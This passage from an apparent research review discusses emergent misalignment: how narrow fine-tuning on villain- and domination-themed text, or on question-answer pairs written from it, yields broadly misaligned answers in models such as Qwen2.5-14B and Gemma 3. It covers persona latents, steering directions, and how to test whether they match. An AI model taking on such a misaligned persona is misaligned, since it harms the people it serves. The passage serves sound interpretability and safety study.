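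Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that activated these latents most, and found pages featuring villains, domination and cynical mockery. Fine-tuning on the human-written pages, tidied into answers to prompts, produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, with only 5 per cent incoherent. In Gemma 3, such pairs produced 10.4 per cent, while pairs written from random pages produced 4.0 per cent at the same training settings, so content and format both seem to matter.

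### Whether the latents and the shared direction match

The 2026 studies do not settle whether the persona latents and the shared direction are the same thing. Nadaf studied a subspace derived from contrasting prompts in Qwen2.5-14B, while Vetter and colleagues studied SAE latents in four other models. Both interpret their results in terms of a persona, but similar interpretations do not establish that the latents and the direction match.

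Comparing a latent with the mean difference within one model would be easy, but the result could easily be misread because ranking latents by their change in activity favours ones close to the mean difference, whatever that difference represents. A latent's rank did not predict how well it steered in any of the four models. On this evidence, a high cosine between a latent and the mean difference would be a poor guide to whether the latent causes misalignment. For a convincing comparison, researchers would need to choose the latent on one set of prompts and compute the mean difference on another. They would also need to include a harmless fine-tune as a baseline and check whether removing either the latent or the mean difference takes away the other's effect.

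The evidence for causal effects is stronger than the evidence for a single shared direction. Before harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B already contained a low-dimensional subspace that can produce broad misalignment when added, and misalignment did not form without it in these experiments. In four other models, some single latents could produce similar behaviour, and some could suppress it after fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning therefore probably draws partly on representations of character that the model already had. It is still unclear whether those representations are one direction or many.
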